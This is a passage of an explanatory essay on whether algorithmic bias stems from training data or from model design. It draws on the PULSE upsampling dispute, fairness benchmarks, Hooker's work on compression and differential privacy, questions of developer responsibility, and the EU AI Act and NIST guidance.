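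Maxim Raginsky, another researcher, objected that people in the field normally explain learning as an interaction between architecture, data, training algorithm and loss function, and can't drop that view when the topic is bias. El Mahdi El Mhamdi compared two loss functions. He wrote that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimised absolute error. He probably has the two reversed, because a squared penalty gives large errors more weight, which helps a badly served minority. In the earlier example of a medical test, it moved the cut-off towards the smaller group. Still, the two loss functions do treat a minority differently on the same data.

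### What later tests of PULSE found

PULSE can't restore the lost detail, because a picture of 16 by 16 pixels has only 256 of them and the sharp version has over a million. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, describe how it invents a face instead. It starts from a random face drawn by StyleGAN, a face generator that other researchers had already trained. It shrinks that face, compares it with the blurred picture, and adjusts the generator's input to reduce the difference:

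mismatch = distance between the shrunken generated face and the blurred picture

A face counts as a solution if the mismatch is small enough. Very many faces qualify for any one blurred picture, so the result depends both on which faces the generator tends to produce and on how the search moves among them.

After the outcry, Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper. They tried searching a different region of the generator's inputs and using many more random starting points, but neither seemed to have an effect. They also tested whether PULSE failed to find a match more often for some groups, using 100 pictures from each. It found one for 79.2% of the pictures of Black people, 83.4% for White people and 90.2% for Latino people. These figures count matching faces of any race, so they don't measure how often PULSE kept a person's race. By elimination, the researchers blamed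 the generator, StyleGAN. An earlier analysis had classified 72.6% of its faces as White.

According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020), the artist Mario Klingemann produced more non-white faces from the same Obama picture and the same StyleGAN by starting the search from different random points. A few pictures of one man are weak evidence, but they conflict with what Menon and colleagues reported. Neither side retrained the generator, so neither could test LeCun's prediction.

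In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) tested PULSE on cats and dogs and found that reversing the imbalance in the training data reversed the bias, as LeCun had said it would. When dogs made up 80% of the generator's training data, PULSE turned 80% of the blurred images of cats into dogs and only 2% of those of dogs into cats. When cats made up 80%, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats and 1% of the cats into dogs.

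But the errors were far more lopsided than the data, and Jalal and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that the blurring is so heavy that any one cat is only twice as likely as any one dog to produce even the most cat-like picture. Because there are four times as many dogs, the probability that this picture shows a dog is still:

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

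An algorithm that maximizes accuracy will draw a dog here. It will also draw a dog for every other picture, because this one was the most cat-like. An 80% skew becomes a 100% skew, as with the nurses in the first section. Jalal and colleagues propose an alternative called Posterior Sampling, which picks at random from the faces or animals that could have produced the blurred picture, in proportion to their probability. For this picture, it would draw a cat one time in three.

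Posterior Sampling turns as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats, so the error rate is higher for whichever animal is less common. If eight of 80 dogs and eight of 20 cats come out as the other animal, the error rate is 10% for dogs and 40% for cats.

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, came closest to the experiment LeCun had described. They trained PULSE's generator and four other methods on FairFace, a collection of about 87,000 faces divided almost evenly between seven racial groups. They then retrained all five on a subset of about 20,000 faces, more than 80% of them White, to match the racial mix of a widely used collection of celebrity faces. They tested the methods on 1,400 blurred pictures, 200 from each group. The table gives the share of sharpened faces that a race classifier put in a different group from the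 original.

| Method | Mostly White training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

pSp uses the same kind of generator as PULSE but trains a second network to find the right input for it directly. Its variant fair-pSp balances the groups during training and adds a penalty for changing a person's race. DDRM and this version of Posterior Sampling build the picture by gradually removing noise.

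Balanced data lowered the error for every method, but the improvement ranged from 2 points for Posterior Sampling to 32 for DDRM. PULSE, the program that started the argument, improved by only 6. The balanced collection was also four times as large, which may explain some of the improvement. The classifier is only about 71% accurate on FairFace. The researchers used only test pictures that it had classified correctly, but it can still misclassify the sharpened faces.

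The researchers also gave the methods pictures with no information about race, made by averaging many faces and shrinking the result to 4 by 4 pixels. After training on mostly White faces, PULSE nearly always drew a White person. After training on balanced faces, it drew no White people, and the classifier labelled almost all of its faces Southeast Asian or Latino. DDRM, trained on the same balanced faces, drew most groups about equally often but drew too few Black people. LeCun was therefore right that different data would change PULSE's default face, but if he thought balanced data would remove the default, he was wrong.

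### The case for putting data first

The best argument for LeCun's position is that data determines which group a bias favours. Jalal and colleagues could make PULSE prefer either cats or dogs by changing the mix of training images. Albiero and colleagues produced a similar reversal by training face recognition networks on only one sex, as did Larrazabal and colleagues with chest X-rays. Changing the architecture, loss function or random seed also affects performance gaps, but a developer can rarely predict which group will benefit.

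Symmetry gives a theoretical reason to attribute bias to the data. Before training, a general-purpose network contains random numbers and no information about women, men or anyone else. If two groups' pictures were equally varied and equally hard to tell apart, swapping the groups in the training data would swap the errors too. Any lasting preference for one group would then have to come from the training examples.

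Yalta and Yalta (2026) take a similar view in *Smart Data Portfolios*, writing that many failures blamed on algorithms originate in the composition and governance of training data. They propose that regulators set limits on the mix of data sources and leave the choice of model to developers. Their evidence is a review of earlier studies, some of which trace harm to labels and badly chosen objectives as well as to groups missing from the data, so it supports paying attention to data more than it supports ranking data above model design as a cause of bias.

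One weakness of the symmetry argument is that real groups differ in ways that interact with neutral-looking rules. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of alphabetical order. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had a surname starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of White people. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically and then couldn't hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Alphabetical order contains no information about race and involves no training data. Correcting the "data" would have meant changing people's names, but random order would have spread the delay evenly.

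A comparable case in language models is the standard text encoding, because of which Khmer needs more tokens than English even when a tokeniser was trained on neither language. The engineers who designed the encoding favoured English before anyone collected a training set.

The experiments on data also can't show that data matters more than design in general. Raising the share of women from 0% to 100% is the largest change a developer could make to it, and there is no equally extreme change of architecture to compare it with. If most real datasets contain between 35% and 50% women, the range that matters in practice is much narrower.

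### Hooker's reply

The best-known answer to the data-first view is *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain. Most real data has a long tail, with many examples of a few common features and few examples of many rare ones, and a model can't fit everything equally well. Hooker compares training to building a house from a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. The data determines what is rare, but the architecture, loss function and other settings determine how much accuracy on rare examples the model gives up for accuracy on common ones.

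The length of training also matters, because networks tend to learn common patterns before rare or difficult ones. A developer who stops early to save money, or because overall accuracy has levelled off, may stop before the network has learned much about a small group.

Hooker's second argument is that datasets are hard to correct in practice. To resample or reweight a dataset, developers must know in advance which attributes will cause trouble, and must have labels for those attributes and for anything that can stand in for them. This is rarely possible with large collections of pictures or text. People may find questions about race or gender intrusive, and datasets define racial categories inconsistently. Governments have the same difficulty. When an executive order told US agencies to assess whether their programmes treated people equitably, 21 of 25 agencies reported substantial problems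 with data, according to *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Agencies rarely collect demographic data, partly because of privacy and paperwork laws.

Jalal and colleagues prove that better records would not settle which groups to use. Suppose a sharpening program must preserve group membership equally often for White people, for Asian people as a whole, and for South Asian and East Asian people separately. If it sometimes turns an East Asian person into a South Asian one, that counts as an error for East Asian people but a success for Asian people as a whole. The success rate for Asian people as a whole is then higher than the rate for the two subgroups, so the rate for White people can't equal both. Unless the program can always tell the two subgroups apart, someone has to choose which grouping to use.

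Posterior Sampling and a method by Hashimoto and colleagues that gives extra weight to examples with high loss are good examples of the kind of remedy Hooker has in mind, because neither needs group labels. However, a developer still needs labels to check whether such a remedy has worked. This requirement weakens Hooker's argument but doesn't defeat it, because a labelled test set of 1,400 faces is much easier to assemble than a labelled training set of 87,000.

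Hooker accepts that skewed data starts the problem. Hooker's essay attributes the errors reported in *Gender Shades*, the failures of image classifiers outside the United States and the stereotypes in text to groups appearing too rarely or too often in the data. But Hooker argues that developers can still make the resulting harm larger or smaller.

### Compression and differential privacy

Hooker's main evidence concerns two techniques that developers use for reasons unrelated to fairness. The first is compression, which makes a trained model small enough for a phone or cheap enough to run for millions of users. Pruning compresses a model by removing the adjustable numbers that seem to matter least, and quantisation does so by storing the remaining ones less precisely. Hooker and colleagues had found in 2019 and 2020 that both methods preserve accuracy on the most frequent features but disproportionately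 harm performance on rare attributes, including combinations that involve gender and age.

Overall accuracy can hide the harm that compression does to rare groups. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures, ten of them from a rare group, and compression causes four new mistakes, all in that group. Accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points overall but by 40 in the rare group. Similarly, a pruning program scores the numbers in a model that serve only rare examples as unimportant, because removing them hardly changes the average.

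Compression can also help developers find the people at risk. Hooker and colleagues pick out the examples on which the compressed and original models disagree. People can then inspect this small set by hand, without group labels. Some researchers have used such disagreements to train compressed models that do less damage.

The second technique is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from a trained model. During training, each example contributes an adjustment to the model's parameters that would reduce the error on that example. Differentially private training clips each adjustment to a fixed maximum size, then adds random noise to their sum to hide each person's contribution.

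The medical test from the first section shows what clipping does. Group A supplies 90% of the data and has a true boundary of 50, while group B supplies 10% and has a true boundary of 40. With a squared penalty, each person pulls the cut-off towards their own group's boundary with a force equal to the distance. Out of every ten people, nine are in A and one is in B, so the cut-off settles at 49, where the nine each pull upwards with a force of 1 and the one pulls downwards with a force of 9.

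Clipping every pull at 1 limits the person in B to a force of 1 against nine people in A, and the cut-off rises until those nine each pull with a force of one ninth.

| Training | Cut-off | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 49.0 | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| With pulls clipped at 1 | 49.9 | 0.1% | 9.9% |

Clipping limits how much any one person's data can change the model, and it most affects the people the model serves badly, because their data would otherwise change it most. The noise adds to the problem because it has to be large enough to hide any one person's effect, whatever the size of their group. It therefore hides the combined effect of ten people much more easily than that of a thousand.

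Hooker cites a 2019 study in which Bagdasaryan and others found the same pattern in real networks. Clipping and noise reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African American English than for other tweets. Developers in health care have good reasons to use both privacy protection and compression, but Hooker warns that they should check which groups lose the most accuracy.

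The essay gives no figures for the size of either effect, so it doesn't show that either is larger than the effect of the data. Both effects also depend on skewed data. If A and B were equally represented in the example, clipping would weaken both groups' influence equally.

### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating where a skew originates, what determines its size, and what is easiest to change.

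LeCun's evidence is mostly about where bias comes from. The preference for dogs over cats clearly came from the data, because it reversed when the skew in the data reversed. But Zhao (2026), in *Is algorithmic bias a data problem?*, challenges the common assumption that a skew gets from society into a model because the algorithm simply preserves the bias in its data. Philosophers who study data largely reject the idea that data has essential features that survive every analysis. Zhao finds it odd that social bias should be an exception, surviving so easily even when people try to remove it.

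The evidence from PULSE supports Zhao's doubt that bias passes through unchanged. With data that was 80% dogs, PULSE produced dogs almost every time, and with a balanced set of faces, it favored two groups. Other methods preserved the proportions much better. Some social biases plausibly survive because training keeps any pattern that lowers the average penalty, and a stereotype that appears in millions of captions lowers it by helping the model predict. Whether a stereotype helps in this way depends on the objective as well as the data.

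It is often impossible to say how much of a skew is due to the data and how much to the model's design. Two methods from the test by Laszkiewicz and colleagues illustrate this.

| | Mostly White data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |
| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% |

Switching from DDRM and mostly White data to Posterior Sampling and balanced data cuts the error by 37 points. If a developer changes the data first, 32 of those points (86%) seem to come from the data and 5 from the method. If the developer changes the method first, 35 points (95%) seem to come from the method and 2 from the data. Both splits are correct because the two causes interact, as Raginsky had objected in 2020, so neither has a fixed share of the improvement.

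The same caution applies to experiments that change only the data or only the model design. The architecture search by Dooley and colleagues found large differences in bias between networks on one kind of data, and differences between random seeds can be about as large as those between datasets. Neither finding tells us what percentage of bias comes from data or model design in other settings.

The easiest remedy doesn't have to address the origin of the bias. Someone using PULSE with mostly White data could collect a balanced dataset and lower the error from 65% to 59%, or switch to Posterior Sampling and lower it to 33% without collecting or labelling any faces, though the pictures would be blurrier. Someone using DDRM would gain nearly as much from balancing the data as from switching methods. For the hospital algorithm, the best remedy was to choose a different label, which was available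 in records the company already had.

It isn't always clear whether a remedy changes the data or the design. LeCun recommended showing the network examples from every category equally often during training. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied that this was also an algorithmic choice. Copying each example from a small group ten times looks like a change to the data, but it has the same effect on the average penalty as multiplying that example's penalty by ten in the loss function, which looks like a change to the design.

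Balancing the data in the final stage of training also doesn't rule out data as the source of bias. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine?*, describes a study of a system for recommending research grants that stayed biased against Black applicants after researchers had balanced the dataset and removed explicit markers of identity. The paper treats this as evidence that bias involves more than imbalanced data. But the system was built on BERT, a language model that had already been trained on a large body of unbalanced text. In discussing PULSE, LeCun had likewise argued that anyone who builds on someone else's trained model inherits its biases.

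### Whether blaming data excuses developers

Charles Isbell, a computer scientist who took part in the 2020 exchange, objected that LeCun's framing moves responsibility away from the people who design algorithms. Hooker makes the same objection and calls the effect diffusion of responsibility, where people don't act because they believe someone else will. If bias is blamed on datasets, a researcher who works on architectures can regard it as someone else's job.

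*Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* reports interviews in which some developers and entrepreneurs accepted that bias was a problem but said that it was unintentional and therefore not theirs to correct. In the same interviews, a researcher who builds AI systems admitted to using biased datasets and explained, "we're using the data we can get".

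However, developers also choose their data. Menon and colleagues picked a generator trained on Flickr faces because its pictures looked good, and evaluated PULSE on photos of celebrities. They noticed the bias only when they looked at faces outside that test set. Deborah Raji told The Verge that failing to test for this was negligent. Better data might not have helped PULSE much, but testing it on varied faces would have exposed the bias before release, whatever the cause.

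The claim that an algorithm can't be biased can even increase the responsibility of the algorithm's makers. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) defends a version of that claim based on technical definitions of "algorithm" and "bias". If the algorithm is only a procedure, the people who develop, validate and deploy the system must answer for what it does.

Stinson avoids the confusion by separating the location of a bias from the responsibility for it. A bias in the dataset doesn't show that the people who collected the data were careless, and programmers who meant well may still have built a biased model. A team might be blameless for a gap in its data that nobody could have foreseen, but negligent for using a dataset whose gaps were well documented. By 2020, two years after *Gender Shades*, the shortage of dark-skinned faces in public collections was well documented.

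### Laws, guidelines and practitioners

The European Union's AI Act puts its most detailed rules on bias in Article 10, which governs the data used for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The article requires datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Developers must examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

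Article 10 also addresses part of Hooker's objection about labels. It lets developers process sensitive information such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but it doesn't oblige anyone to provide that information. The Act also covers sources of bias beyond datasets. Article 15 requires developers to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning from their own outputs. But Article 10 would not require a company to check how compressing a model affected a small group. The company would have to catch that through the Act's general duties on risk management and testing.

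Under the original Act, these rules would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

NIST's Special Publication 1270, from 2022, divides bias into systemic bias from institutions and society, human bias from how people think, and statistical and computational bias. NIST warns that most efforts focus on the last of these, including how representative the datasets are, and overlook the other two. This criticism applies to both sides in the PULSE exchange, since replacing a loss function and replacing a dataset are both technical remedies. The publication is guidance and does not bind American companies.

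Ethics guidelines have tended to support LeCun's view. Arriagada-Bruneau cites a review by Fjeld and others of 36 guidelines, which found that many named biased data as the source of discrimination and few recognised the role of people and institutions. The call for representative data is popular partly because it's hard to object to. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* describes the need for such data as a truism among fairness researchers, and says that how to collect it is an unsolved problem.

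People who build AI systems also mostly talk about data. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. The practitioners said that concerns about fairness often arose early in a project because of unrepresentative data, unequal numbers, bad labels or gaps in coverage. They usually responded by plotting, cleaning, balancing and adding to the data. Boufaied and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 267 practitioners, which found that they gave priority to collecting better data while academic research concentrated on correcting algorithms.

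This is good evidence of where practitioners look for bias, but weaker evidence of where it comes from. A team that counts the people from each group in its dataset will find any shortage, but it won't notice the effect of pruning or early stopping unless it compares versions of the model group by group. Many of the teams didn't even do the data work consistently, and they often put accuracy, missing features and deadlines ahead of fairness.
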